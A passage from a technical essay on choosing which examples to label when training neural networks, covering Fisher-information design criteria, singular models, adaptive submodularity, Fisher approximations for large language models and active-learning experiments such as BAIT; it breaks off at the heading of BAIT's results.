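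Singularity also changes the amount of error. In a regular model with d parameters and n labels, the average predictive error of a Bayesian fit is about d/(2n). In a singular model it is λ/n, where λ depends on the true function and is at most d/2 if the model can represent that function. Watanabe and Amari analyze a model like the one above, but with a single a and N values of b, each multiplying a different feature. If the true function is zero, the error is 1/(2n), compared with N/(2n) for an ordinary regression on the same features.

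Watanabe and Amari show that the effect extends to the neighbourhood of a singular point, where n labels are barely enough to distinguish the true function from zero. This matters because the truth will seldom lie exactly at a singular point in real data. The error in this neighbourhood is always below the regular value with four or more features, but can be slightly above it with two or three. A company training a million-parameter model on 1,000 labels is probably in this near-singular case.

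Murfet and colleagues argue that 2λ is the right count of effective parameters. Varadarajan and colleagues prove that in an attention head whose matrices have full rank, 2λ equals the number of parameters minus the k² uninformed directions. But if the true product AB′ has rank 10 instead of 128, only about 82,000 of the million directions change the predictions to first order at a balanced choice of A and B. As in the example with ab, the others matter only through higher-order terms, which the Fisher information omits.

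This weakens the link between the D-criterion and information gain. The formula ½ log det(I + M/r) is exact for the linear model described earlier, but for a network it relies on the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution with covariance (M + rI)⁻¹. Murfet and colleagues call the Laplace approximation invalid for singular models. In their experiments on small regression networks, Laplace approximations had predictive errors at least ten times those of the alternatives. But they expect the approximation to be sound when it covers only the last layer and treats the layers below as fixed, because the model is then linear in its remaining parameters. That is a good argument for the last-layer approximation, which people usually justify on the grounds that it takes less computation.

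For a full network, the D-criterion's score no longer measures how much the labels will reduce uncertainty. The log determinant is still larger when the gradients point in different directions, and none of these results prove that the criterion chooses bad examples.

### Asking only for what the predictions need

A singular matrix is acceptable if the missing directions don't affect the predictions of interest. Kurniawan, Neilsen and colleagues (2024), in *An information-matching approach to optimal experimental design and active learning*, build a selection method on this idea. The user first states how precise the predictions must be, as a covariance matrix V. Let K be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of those predictions. The information needed is

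R = K′V⁻¹K

Each candidate m then gets a weight w, which is the precision its label should have. The method finds the non-negative weights with the smallest total such that

Σ w I(m) − R

has no negative eigenvalues, where I(m) is the candidate's information at a noise variance of 1. This is a convex problem, so standard solvers can handle it. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that the variance of the predictions then stays within the target, up to small terms from the model's nonlinearity.

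Suppose the pool holds the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only the first parameter matters, with a target variance of 0.1. Then R = diag(10, 0), and the method puts a weight of 10 on the first input and 0 on the second. If one judge's answer has a variance of 1, this weight means asking ten judges the same question. The A-criterion would score this plan as infinitely bad.

The paper's examples come from engineering and physics. To locate two sound sources in a shallow ocean, the method used 5 per cent of the candidate receiver positions, without having to determine every property of the sea floor. Another example fits a 15-parameter model of the forces between atoms in molybdenum disulfide. Seven of 2,000 candidate atomic configurations were enough to predict how the energy changes under strain to within the 10 per cent target.

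These models have few parameters and few predictions of interest. Large networks are harder to handle. The weighted sum can match R only if its rank is at least as high as R's. If the company wants accurate predictions for 10,000 varied messages, R could have a rank of 10,000, and 1,000 yes-or-no labels could never satisfy the condition. The company would have to count a prior as part of the information or accept less precision in the weaker directions. Kurniawan and colleagues leave larger machine-learning models to future work.

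The matrices also depend on the current parameter values, so when the estimates are likely to change, Kurniawan and colleagues recompute the weights after each round of labeling and refitting. They keep the larger of the old and new weights for each example, and stop when the weights converge.

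## What is proved when information depends on the parameters being learned

Outside linear regression, the information matrix usually depends on θ, so the best examples to label depend on the parameters that the labels are meant to estimate. The standard workaround is to assume a value of θ and compute the best design for it. Statisticians call the result a locally optimal design, a term that goes back to Chernoff's *Locally Optimal Designs for Estimating Parameters* (1953). Chernoff showed that, for large budgets, such a design can estimate all k parameters of a model with no more than k(k + 1)/2 distinct inputs, each repeated in a fixed proportion, so a model with one parameter needs only one input.

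### What a wrong guess costs

If p is the probability of a yes, a label at x in a one-parameter logistic regression carries information

x²p(1 − p)

A larger x increases the first factor but pushes p towards 0 or 1, which shrinks the second. For positive θ and x, the product is largest when θx is about 2.4 and p is about 0.92.

If the buyer guesses that θ is 0.5, the best input appears to be x = 4.8. But if θ is really 2, the answer at 4.8 is almost certain to be yes, and the label carries only 0.0016 units of information. A label at x = 1.2 would have carried 0.11, so the buyer gets 1.4 per cent of the information available.

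| Basis for the choice | Input chosen | Share of the best information if θ = 0.5 | Share if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess of 0.5 | 4.8 | 100% | 1.4% |
| Guess of 1.5 | 1.6 | 31% | 88% |
| Guess of 2 | 1.2 | 19% | 100% |
| Average over 0.5 and 2 | 1.9 | 41% | 72% |

Guessing θ too high is much safer here than guessing it too low. The last row gives the input with the highest average log information, treating the two values of θ as equally likely. Averaging the information itself would again give an input of about 4.8, because the best available information is 16 times as large when θ is 0.5 as when it is 2.

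Averaging over any set of plausible parameter values also preserves the 63 per cent greedy guarantee for the log determinant with a ridge, provided the list is fixed in advance. This follows because a sum of submodular functions with non-negative weights is submodular, as Golovin and Krause (2010) point out in *Adaptive Submodularity*. Tarek cautions that averaging over a prior assumes that the model is correct and the prior is not too far off.

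### Starting with a random sample

Another remedy is to spend part of the budget on a rough estimate of θ. Chaudhuri and colleagues analyse a method with two phases:

1. Label m₁ examples drawn at random from the pool and fit a first estimate, θ₁.
2. Treat θ₁ as the truth and find the sampling weights that minimise the V-criterion over the whole pool. Draw m₂ examples, most of them by these weights and a share m₂^(−1/6) at random. Label them and fit the final estimate to these labels alone.

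With m₂ = 1,000, about 32 per cent of the second-phase draws are random. These random draws ensure that the second sample gives some information in every direction that matters for the pool, even if θ₁ was misleading.

Let V* be the lowest value of the V-criterion, per label, that a buyer who already knew θ could achieve. The theorem says that, with high probability over the first phase, the expected excess loss is at most

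((β + 1)/(β − 1))⁴ × V*/m₂

plus terms that become negligible as m₂ grows. The number β, which must be at least 10, describes how good the first estimate is: every example's information at θ₁ must be within a fraction 1/β of its information at the truth. The multiplier is 2.2 for β = 10 and 1.08 for β = 100, but the required m₁ grows with β². A matching lower bound shows that sampling plans for maximum likelihood cannot do better than V*/m₂, apart from smaller terms. Further rounds of selection therefore gain little in large samples.

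The theorem requires labels that come from the model, a convex loss and a pool whose information matrix is invertible. Each example's matrix of second derivatives must not depend on its label, and the buyer must be able to label the same example more than once.

The proof requires a very accurate θ₁. In the logistic example, with a true θ of 2, inputs up to 4.8 and β = 10, θ₁ must be within about 0.02 of θ. Getting the standard error down to 0.02 would take about 23,000 labels, even if all of them were at the best input. In practice a much rougher estimate is useful, as the 88 per cent in the table shows, so the proof probably requires far more accuracy than the method needs.

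### Refitting after every label

A buyer can also refit θ after every label. Freise, Gaffke and Schwabe study this approach in *The adaptive Wynn-algorithm in generalized linear models with univariate response* (2019). They adapt Henry Wynn's 1970 algorithm, which at each step labels the input with the largest prediction variance, the greedy choice under the D-criterion. They prove that in logistic regression and related models, the estimate converges to the true θ, and the information matrix per label converges to that of the D-optimal design for the true θ. *Convergence of least squares estimators in the adaptive Wynn algorithm* (2019) extends the result to a class of nonlinear regressions.

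Freise and colleagues assume that the model is correct, that the set of possible parameters is bounded, and that the starting sample provides information about every direction in parameter space. Their theorem describes what happens as the number of labelled examples grows without limit, but it gives no bound for a budget of 1,000 labels.

The proof also relies on each example's gradient keeping its direction as θ changes. This holds in logistic regression, where changing θ changes only the gradient's length. So if the labeled examples' gradients span every direction at one value of θ, they do so at every value. In a network, training can also change the gradients' directions, so spanning every direction at one value of θ doesn't guarantee it at another.

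### Why the guarantee does not carry across retraining

For a fixed θ, log det(I + M/r) is submodular, whether the gradients come from a logistic regression or a network. Retraining changes θ, which changes the information matrices of the examples already selected, so each round maximizes a different function. Within a round, greedy selection achieves at least 63 per cent of the best gain possible for that batch, as measured by the current model. No theorem combines these per-round guarantees into one for all the selected examples, as measured by the final model.

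In the logistic example, suppose the starting estimate is 0.5 and the ridge term, r = 0.1, pulls later estimates towards it. A label at x = 4.8 scores 2.92 nats, after which a label at x = 1.2 would add only 0.16. If the first label is yes, refitting moves the estimate to 0.96, where the first label scores only 1.17 nats and the label at 1.2 would add 0.60. If the first label is no, the gain at 1.2 also rises, to 0.36. Lazy evaluation is therefore unsafe across rounds, because a gain computed before retraining is no longer an upper bound on the gain afterwards.

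Part of the guarantee still holds if retraining changes the matrices only slightly. If each example's information changes by at most a fraction δ in every direction, the log determinant of any list stays between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times its old value. A greedy list chosen before retraining therefore achieves at least 0.63(1 − δ)/(1 + δ) of the best value afterwards, which is 52 per cent for δ = 0.1.

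Logistic regression can meet this condition because retraining changes only the lengths of the gradients. In a network with yes-or-no labels, retraining can also change the direction of an example's gradient g, and even a slight change in direction breaks the condition. The matrix gg′ contains no information in directions perpendicular to g, so any information there after retraining is an infinite proportional increase. This does not show that greedy selection fails, and how far gradients turn in practice has to be measured.

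In *Gone Fishing*, which introduced BAIT, Ash, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) accept that the classical conditions "certainly do not hold in the neural setting". BAIT uses Fisher information for the last layer only and recomputes it after each round of training. If all the earlier layers are frozen, a two-class output is an ordinary logistic regression, and the theorems on two phases and refitting can apply again. This requires the logistic model to be correct for the frozen features, which is a strong assumption.

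Adding input variables to the model changes the function, as retraining does. In *Greedy Active Learning Algorithm for Logistic Regression Models*, Hsu, Chang and Chen (2018) collect labels in batches, using the D-criterion to choose among examples near the decision boundary. They also add variables as they go, so even the size of the information matrix changes from one round to the next.

### A condition for choosing with feedback

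Golovin and Krause developed a theory of policies, which are rules for choosing each query based on the answers so far. Seeing those answers can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. In the binary search described earlier, a list of queries fixed in advance would have to include nearly every point.

The theory of adaptive submodularity scores a set of queried examples by a function that may depend on the answers. The function is adaptive submodular if an example's expected gain, given the answers so far, never rises as more answers arrive. If the expected gain is also never negative, the greedy policy achieves at least 63 per cent of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of queries. Errors in estimating the gains weaken this guarantee gradually. If each chosen example has at least half the largest expected gain, the policy still achieves at least 39 per cent.

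The condition holds when answers are noise-free and the score is the prior probability of the hypotheses ruled out. Suppose the hypotheses still standing that predict yes to some query have total probability a, and those that predict no have b. The query will rule out b with probability a/(a + b), and a with probability b/(a + b), so the expected reduction is

2ab/(a + b)

This increases with both a and b. Further answers can only make a and b smaller, so the expected reduction never rises.

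The condition also holds for the D-criterion in linear regression with known noise, because the gains there do not depend on the answers.

Information gain can violate adaptive submodularity when labels are noisy. Suppose the company is 99 per cent sure that customers prefer the first of two styles, and each judge reports the true preference 90 per cent of the time. An oversight query gives 0.017 nats of information about the preference. If the judge picks the second style, the company's confidence drops to 92 per cent and the next query gives 0.125 nats, about seven times as much. Adaptive submodularity requires the gain to fall after every possible answer. The BatchBALD guarantee, which applies to a list of queries fixed in advance, requires only that the gain fall on average over the possible answers, and here it does. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) reports the same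 limit for queries that ask people to rank items, where the guarantee no longer holds once later queries depend on earlier answers.

Greedy selection can do very badly when labels are noisy. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) treats each combination of a hypothesis and a pattern of label errors as a separate noise-free case. The learner needs to identify only the hypothesis, so cases that share a hypothesis form one class. The paper constructs problems with n cases where greedily maximising information about the class needs on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the best policy, because some tests are useful only in combination.

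The replacement score counts the pairs of cases from different classes in which at least one case has been ruled out, weighted by probability. The score is adaptive submodular, and its greedy policy has an expected cost at most (2 ln(1/q) + 1) times the lowest possible, where q is the probability of the least likely case.

This is little help for neural networks. If each of a million parameters could take just two equally likely values, the factor would be about 1.4 million, and there would be too many cases to list. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) proves weaker guarantees when the condition fails by a limited amount, similar to those α gives for the A-criterion. It bounds the size of the failure for choosing features and for spreading influence through a social network, but neither problem involves retraining a neural network.

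### When the model is wrong

The theorems on two phases and on refitting assume that labels come from the model at some true θ. When they do not, two matrices that were equal come apart. Let H be the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood for the chosen examples, and J the covariance of their total score. In a correct model both equal M. In general the covariance of the estimate is approximately

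H⁻¹JH⁻¹

which statisticians call the sandwich form. The proof of Chaudhuri and colleagues starts from an error formula of this shape and reduces it to the Fisher ratio by assuming a correct model. Without that assumption, the D- and A-criteria optimise the wrong matrix.

Suppose a one-parameter linear regression assumes a noise variance of 1 everywhere. Long messages have x = 2 and short ones have x = 1, so the criteria rank long messages higher. Under this assumption, a hundred long messages would give an estimate with variance 1/400 = 0.0025. But long messages are hard to label, and their true noise variance is 100. H is therefore 400, J is 40,000, and the estimate's actual variance is J/H² = 0.25. A hundred short messages, whose noise variance is 1 as assumed, would have given 0.01. For oversight queries, the logistic model of pairwise choice may also be wrong.

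Fitting the wrong kind of curve causes a different problem, because it changes the value that the estimate approaches. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to y = x², labels at the two ends give a flat line at 1. Over a pool spread evenly between −1 and 1, that line has a mean squared error of 0.53, while the best straight line, which is flat at 1/3, has an error of 0.09. If half the labels come from the ends and half from random draws, the fitted line approaches a flat line at 2/3 and the error falls to 0.20.

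### Reweighting the selected examples

Weighting the examples can remove the rest of this bias. Each example's weight is proportional to how common it is in the pool and inversely proportional to its chance of selection. In the mixed sample above, this returns the line to 1/3. If the straight-line model were correct, the sample would need no correction, because selecting by x does not change the distribution of y at that x.

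Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive such weights for selecting from a fixed pool without repeats. With their weights, the average loss on the selected examples is an unbiased estimate of the average loss on new data, for any fixed model. This requires every unselected example to have some chance of being selected next. Greedy selection violates this condition because it gives all but one example no chance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest selecting at random with probabilities that rise with the score, or occasionally selecting an example uniformly at random.

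When only occasional purchases are random, the importance-weight correction can make the fit nearly ignore most of the labels. Suppose the company buys 1,000 labels from its 100,000 messages, choosing greedily nine times in ten and at random otherwise. The correction gives each random purchase a weight of about 10 and each greedy one a weight of 0.01 or less. The reweighted fit then depends almost entirely on about 100 random labels and hardly uses the 900 greedy ones. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes more generally that importance weights correct the bias but add variance. Selection probabilities that rise smoothly with the score spread the weights more evenly.

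Farquhar and colleagues found that their weights improved linear regression, where the model was too simple to match the data. They also tested Bayesian neural networks with about 80,000 parameters on MNIST, with unbalanced classes and some wrong labels. The weights removed the bias in the estimated loss without increasing its variance, yet training with them gave slightly worse test loss and accuracy. In other versions of the experiment, the weights made little difference or slightly hurt performance.

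They attribute this to two biases cancelling. Selected examples are harder than typical ones, so the unweighted training loss overstates the error on new data, while overfitting makes it understate that error. Removing only the first bias leaves the second. Their measurements on MNIST fit this explanation, since the two biases had opposite signs and similar sizes, but a company still cannot know in advance whether they will cancel on its own data. The case for weights is stronger when the company uses selected labels to test a model already trained on other data, because the model has not been fitted to those labels.

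## What is measured in trained networks

The full Fisher information matrix of a large language model is too big to store. A weight matrix with m rows and n columns has mn weights, so its information matrix is mn by mn. *Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (2026) puts the full matrix at 10^18 to 10^22 entries. Researchers therefore measure samples or parts of the matrix, or a substitute that is easier to compute.

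### How many directions carry the information

In neural networks measured around 2017 and 2018, most eigenvalues were close to zero and a few were much larger. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) reviews this work and finds that the eigenvalues in a trained network decay exponentially.

The spectrum of the information matrix can be estimated from inner products between gradients, without computing the full matrix. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) does this for a network trained on CIFAR-10, using 1,500 images at several stages of training. Each image has ten possible labels, so the inner products form a 15,000-by-15,000 matrix, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the information matrix estimated from those images. The estimate's rank therefore can't exceed 15,000, even if the true matrix's rank is higher.

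This limit matters more for recent measurements on language models. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) counts the directions that account for 95 per cent of the gradient covariance, and finds about 96 for Mistral-7B, 100 for Qwen3-14B and 107 for DeepSeek-R1-14B. Each estimate uses only 200 text prefixes, so a larger sample could well give a higher count. The gradients do overlap, since 200 perpendicular gradients of equal length would have given a count of 190. The paper warns against reading these figures as properties of the models.

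The number of components needed also depends on how much of the gradient they must reproduce. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) measures Pythia-1B's gradient with respect to the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Fewer than 1,000 components reproduce 70 per cent of this gradient, but reproducing 99.9 per cent takes up to 30,000 when the batch has 500,000 tokens.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) studies information about a model's internal activations instead of its weights. In models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the eigenvalues fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, at least from the 2nd to the 80th. If 1,000 directions followed this rule exactly, with eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the top 24 would hold half the total, but reaching 95 per cent would take about 690.

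Picozzi also uses a softer count, the effective dimension, in which a direction with eigenvalue λ counts as λ/(λ + r). In the same example it is 6.5 for r = 1, 46 for r = 0.1 and 239 for r = 0.01. If r is the ridge term, this is roughly the number of directions in which the labels provide more information than the prior does, so it depends on the prior as well as the network.

Eigenvalues smaller than the precision of the computation also make the D-, A- and E-criteria sensitive to rounding error, unless the ridge is large enough to hide it. Many eigenvalues are this small in the "sloppy" models that Kurniawan and colleagues describe, whose eigenvalues are spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude.

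Several of the largest measurements are of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a power law bounds most of the Hessian spectrum of a Llama 2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics. This analysis ignores links between layers. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimate the spectrum of a model with 120 billion parameters and find large negative eigenvalues. An information matrix can't have negative eigenvalues, so the Hessian is a poor substitute for it in that model. They also find that using 30 times as much data hardly changes the Hessian spectrum of the smaller Pythia-160M, which suggests that a modest sample may be enough to estimate eigenvalues.

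A gradient spectrum measured in one model may not apply to another. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) computed a gradient for each held-out text sequence with respect to one attention matrix in the last block of GPT-style models. The 12-layer models were trained towards the same loss, but their gradient spectra differed markedly between architectures. How concentrated the gradients were also depended on the weight matrix chosen.

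A low effective rank doesn't show that selected examples would beat random ones. Consider two pools whose average information matrix is diag(1, 0.01). In the first pool, half the gradients are (1, 0.1) and half are (1, −0.1). A random sample of 1,000 gives about diag(1000, 10), and no selection can do noticeably better. In the second pool, 99 per cent of the gradients are (1.005, 0) and 1 per cent are (0, 1). A random sample of 1,000 again gives about diag(1000, 10), but taking 500 of each kind gives diag(505, 500), which cuts the total variance by a factor of 25. The two pools have the same spectrum, but the benefit of selection differs because it depends on how the information is divided among the examples.

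### What each approximation leaves out

Suppose the company uses Llama 2-7B with a single yes-or-no output in place of its usual output over the vocabulary. The model then has about 6.6 billion weights, most of them in 224 matrices across 32 layers.

| Approximation | Entries to store | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| None (full matrix) | 4.4 × 10^19 | Nothing |
| One exact block per weight matrix | 2.3 × 10^17 | Links between weight matrices |
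| Adapter weights only | 1.8 × 10^13 | Information about the frozen weights |
| Kronecker factors | 1.8 × 10^10 | Links between weight matrices, and some within each |
| Diagonal | 6.6 × 10^9 | All links between weights |
| Random projection to 8,192 dimensions | 6.7 × 10^7 | Exact inner products |
| Last layer only | 1.7 × 10^7 | All earlier layers |

The diagonal approximation doesn't show when two parameters are confounded. In the earlier example, a hundred labels on the input (1, 1) left θ₁ − θ₂ completely unknown. The diagonal of that information matrix is (100, 100), while dividing the labels between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (50, 50). The D- and A-criteria, computed from these diagonals, would both wrongly favor putting all the labels on (1, 1).

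Using separate blocks overstates how much information one label provides. A yes-or-no label gives information about only one direction, but with separate blocks it appears to do so for one direction in every block. If the label's gradient has length 1 and is spread evenly over 32 layers, and r = 0.001, the true D-gain is log 1,001 = 6.9. With one block per layer, the gain appears to be 111.

Granziol and Juarev tested how much of the Hessian lies outside the layer blocks. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, then repeated this for each layer with the vector set to zero everywhere else. For Qwen-0.6B on WikiText, the two results had a relative error of 0.94 and an average cosine of 0.31, so a layer's own block accounted for about a tenth of the squared length. For a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model fine-tuned on code, the error was 1.21 and the cosine was 0.004.

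I put less weight on the second result. With a random vector, the contributions from a layer's own block and from the other layers should be uncorrelated on average, so the error shouldn't be much above 1. Numerical noise may explain part of the excess.

Kronecker factors compress each block further. For one example in a simple layer, the gradient of the weight matrix is ba′, where a is the layer's input and b is the gradient with respect to its output. The approximation averages aa′ and bb′ separately, then multiplies every entry of one average by every entry of the other. In effect, it pairs each input with every example's output gradient, not just its own.

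The Kronecker approximation can break greedy selection. Suppose one example has a = b = (1, 0), another has a = b = (0, 1), and r = 0.01. The two labels give information about two directions, and the true D-score is 9.2, but the Kronecker version counts four directions and gives a score of 15.7. Adding a third example with a = (1, 0) and b = 0, which carries no information, leaves the true score unchanged but lowers the Kronecker score to 15.5. The Kronecker score is therefore not monotone, so the 63 per cent guarantee doesn't apply to it.

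The factors may be compressible. *DiaBlo* (2025) finds that the inputs and output gradients all have low effective rank in one randomly chosen layer of a Llama3-8B model fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Compressing them would save storage but would not fix the false pairings.

The last-layer approximation avoids this problem, but two examples can look alike in the last layer and quite different in earlier ones. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) shows that, in simple feedforward networks, the inner product of two examples' gradients is exactly a sum over layers. Each term is the similarity of the layer's inputs multiplied by the similarity of its output gradients. The approximation keeps only the last layer's term. If both similarities are the same at every layer, that term gives the full inner product up to a constant factor.

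Random projection keeps contributions from every layer. It multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix, which shortens it to 8,192 numbers. This typically changes squared distances between gradients by about 1.6 per cent. Storing the projected gradients for 100,000 messages takes 8.2 × 10^8 numbers, compared with 6.6 × 10^14 for the full gradients. For the D-criterion with a ridge, random projection loses far less than the diagonal or separate blocks do, but it still requires computing every gradient once.

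LoRA, the common type of adapter, freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices. Training changes only the thin matrices, so the frozen weights can be ignored without loss. The table assumes adapters of rank 8 on two attention matrices per layer, which gives 4.2 million trainable weights. *AdaFish* (2024) notes that even one thin matrix, with n rows and r columns, has an nr-by-nr information matrix, and that the Kronecker version of that matrix still needs an n-by-n factor. For n = 4,096 and r = 8, the full matrix has about 1.1 billion entries and the factor has about 17 million.

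LoRA usually starts with one of its two thin matrices set to zero, so the gradient for the other starts at zero. As in the earlier model y = abx, half the adapter weights appear to carry no information until training begins.

### Using observed labels instead of predicted ones

The empirical Fisher uses the observed label instead of averaging over the model's predicted labels. *Complete-SVD* (2026) describes this as a common approximation for language models. Because the empirical Fisher needs the observed label, it can be used only for subset selection.

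The true and empirical Fisher information can rank examples very differently. If a logistic model predicts yes with probability 0.99, the true information is 0.0099xx′. The empirical version is 0.0001xx′ if the label is yes, which is 99 times too small, and 0.98xx′ if the label is no, which is 99 times too large. A mislabelled example can therefore look extremely informative.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that the Fisher and empirical Fisher matrices agree at the fitted parameters if the model is correct and there is enough data for its size. They doubt that large networks meet these conditions. They also compared the training steps they got by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of each matrix. In a linear regression on Boston house prices, the two steps sometimes pointed in almost opposite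 directions, but on another dataset, a1a, the approximation worked well.

Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, computed both matrices exactly for five small architectures, from logistic regression to convolutional networks. They made this feasible by shrinking images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN to 7 by 7 grey pixels. The matrices soon became closely aligned during training, but the empirical one was larger, and the difference could remain substantial even when the training loss was low. If the totals align, the scores of individual examples can still be wrong by a factor of 99, so alignment does not make a ranking of examples reliable.

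Kunstner and colleagues recommend drawing a label from the model's own predictions, which gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher matrix without extra computation. The estimate works well for a total over many examples but is risky for choosing between them. Suppose the model predicts yes with probability 0.99 for all 100,000 messages. About 1,000 of them will draw the label no, and each will score 99 times its true information. If we then select the 1,000 highest-scoring messages, nearly all of them could be there by chance. For a yes-or-no label, the exact average takes no more computation than a draw, so it can be used instead. A language model that chooses among thousands of tokens at each position needs several draws per example.

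In *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested larger models: the language model T5-base with adapters or trainable prompts on the GLUE tasks, and an image model with adapters on CIFAR-100. Their rescaled empirical Fisher produced training steps closer to exact natural-gradient steps than either the ordinary empirical Fisher or the version that samples one label per example. It needs the observed labels, so it doesn't help a buyer who doesn't have them yet.

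### How far gradients move during training

If gradients keep their directions during training, a company can rank the whole pool once and buy all its labels together. *Calibrating your confidence* notes that, in theory, the curvature stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide networks. In finite networks it can change. Thomas and colleagues found that the Hessian was poorly aligned with the Fisher matrix at the start of training and closely aligned soon afterwards, so at least one of them must have changed considerably.

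The most useful figures for fine-tuning come from *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), which measures the cosine between gradients at different steps near the start of training. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The paper fine-tunes Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, both with supervised training on worked answers and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores the model's own answers.

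| Model | Cosine, supervised | Cosine, GRPO | Effective rank, supervised | Effective rank, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.87 | 0.08 | 2.3 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.78 | −0.04 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.54 | 0.27 | 12.6 | 5.9 |

A cosine of 0.87 corresponds to a turn of about 30 degrees. If a single example's gradient turned that far, a quarter of its information would move out of the original direction. At a cosine of 0.54, the figure for the instruction-tuned model, 71 per cent would move. A company adapting a model that already follows instructions therefore has more reason to be cautious about reusing an old ranking of examples.

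These cosines are only a rough guide, because each step's gradient is an average over a batch. Different batches can give different gradients even if the model hasn't changed, which would exaggerate the drift. Averaging can also hide large changes in the gradients of individual examples.

*Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) follows three speech language models through fine-tuning and measures how the gradients' squared length is divided among independent directions. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the division was fairly even from the early steps in FireRed-LLM, while in Qwen3-ASR it shifted before settling. In failed runs at 10⁻³, it often kept shifting or stayed concentrated in a few directions. The study uses only five gradients at a time, and the directions can rotate even when their shares stay the same.

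Counts of directions also need a baseline. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counts the singular values of a fine-tuning update that exceed 1 per cent of the largest, and gets 97 per cent of full rank. The difference between two random initialisations of the same model gives 99.6 per cent, so this measure barely distinguishes a real update from noise.

None of these fine-tuning studies reports how much the direction of an example's gradient changes between the start and end of training, which is what a label buyer most needs to know. The company could measure this on its own model. After buying a first batch of labels and training on it, the company could recompute the gradients of a few thousand unlabelled messages and run greedy selection on them twice, once with the old gradients and once with the new. If the two selections had similar D-scores under the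 new gradients, it could safely buy the next batch from the old ranking, even if the selections contained different messages.

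## What retraining experiments found for classifiers and regression networks

A batch of examples can score well on an information criterion and still produce a mediocre model. To test whether a criterion reduces the number of labels needed, researchers hide the labels of a labeled dataset. They reveal the labels of a small random sample and train a network on it. Then they use the criterion to select a batch, reveal its labels, retrain the network, measure its accuracy on separate test examples, and repeat. For comparison, they train a second network on the same number of labeled examples, chosen at random.

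The gain over random selection can be measured as extra accuracy or as labels saved. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), random selection reached a final accuracy of 61.9 per cent, and a method called BADGE reached 64.6 per cent with the same number of labels. BADGE had reached 60.5 per cent with half the labels and 63.1 per cent with three quarters. It therefore passed random selection's final accuracy with between half and three quarters of the labels, which is more impressive than the 2.7-point gain in final accuracy.

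Comparisons between studies are much less reliable than comparisons within a study. According to the review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), the reported accuracy of random selection varies by up to 13 per cent between studies that use the same dataset and settings. That is larger than most of the gains below, so each method needs to be compared with several runs of random selection from the same study.

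These experiments only simulate collecting labels. Revealing a stored label costs nothing and always works, whereas the company's experts may disagree, make mistakes or charge more for difficult messages. The company would also have to pay for test labels to check whether selection is helping.

### Cohn's robot arm

In *Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design* (1993), Cohn trained a small network to predict the tip position of a two-jointed robot arm from its joint angles. At each step the learner could turn the joints by up to 36 and 18 degrees and observe the result. It chose the move it expected to reduce the average prediction variance most, which is greedy selection under the V-criterion. Averaged over 12 runs, the error fell much faster than with random movement and settled at a lower level.

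Cohn also checked the reasoning behind the criterion, which few later studies do. For a network trained on 50 examples, the predicted fall in variance agreed fairly well with the actual fall after retraining. The link between variance and error was weaker. Some moves cut the variance a lot but hardly changed the error, because the network's predictions were confident but wrong in part of the input space. Cohn considered this the more troubling problem, since selecting examples by variance may then skip the ones that would correct those predictions.

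### How BAIT works

BAIT, from Ash and colleagues, applies the V-criterion to much larger networks. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute the information matrix I(x) of every example in the pool for the last layer only, averaging over the labels the network predicts.
2. Average these matrices over the pool to get L. Set M to a ridge term plus the information from the examples already labelled.
3. Add the example that gives the smallest tr((M + I(x))⁻¹L), update M, and continue until the batch is twice the required size.
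4. Remove examples one at a time, always dropping the one whose removal raises the trace least, until half the batch remains.
5. Buy the labels, retrain the network from a random start and recompute the matrices.

Ash and colleagues added the backward pass in step 4 because the trace is not submodular. The backward pass fixes the earlier three-example counterexample to greedy A-selection. With a budget of two, the forward pass selects all three examples, then the backward pass drops c and keeps the best pair. However, the method has no general guarantee. Ash and colleagues tested it on MNIST, acquiring 50 batches of ten examples, and report only that it sometimes improves performance. Selecting more than twice the batch size in the forward pass brought no further improvement.

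The computation is affordable because one example informs few directions. With k classes, I(x) can be written as VV′, where V has only k columns, and adding the example lowers the trace by

tr(V′M⁻¹LM⁻¹V(I + V′M⁻¹V)⁻¹)

With 512 features and ten classes, M has 5,120 rows, but BAIT only needs to invert one new 10 by 10 matrix for each candidate. After choosing an example, BAIT uses the same small inverse to update M⁻¹, with a k-column version of the inverse formula from the proof of diminishing returns.

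### BAIT's own results

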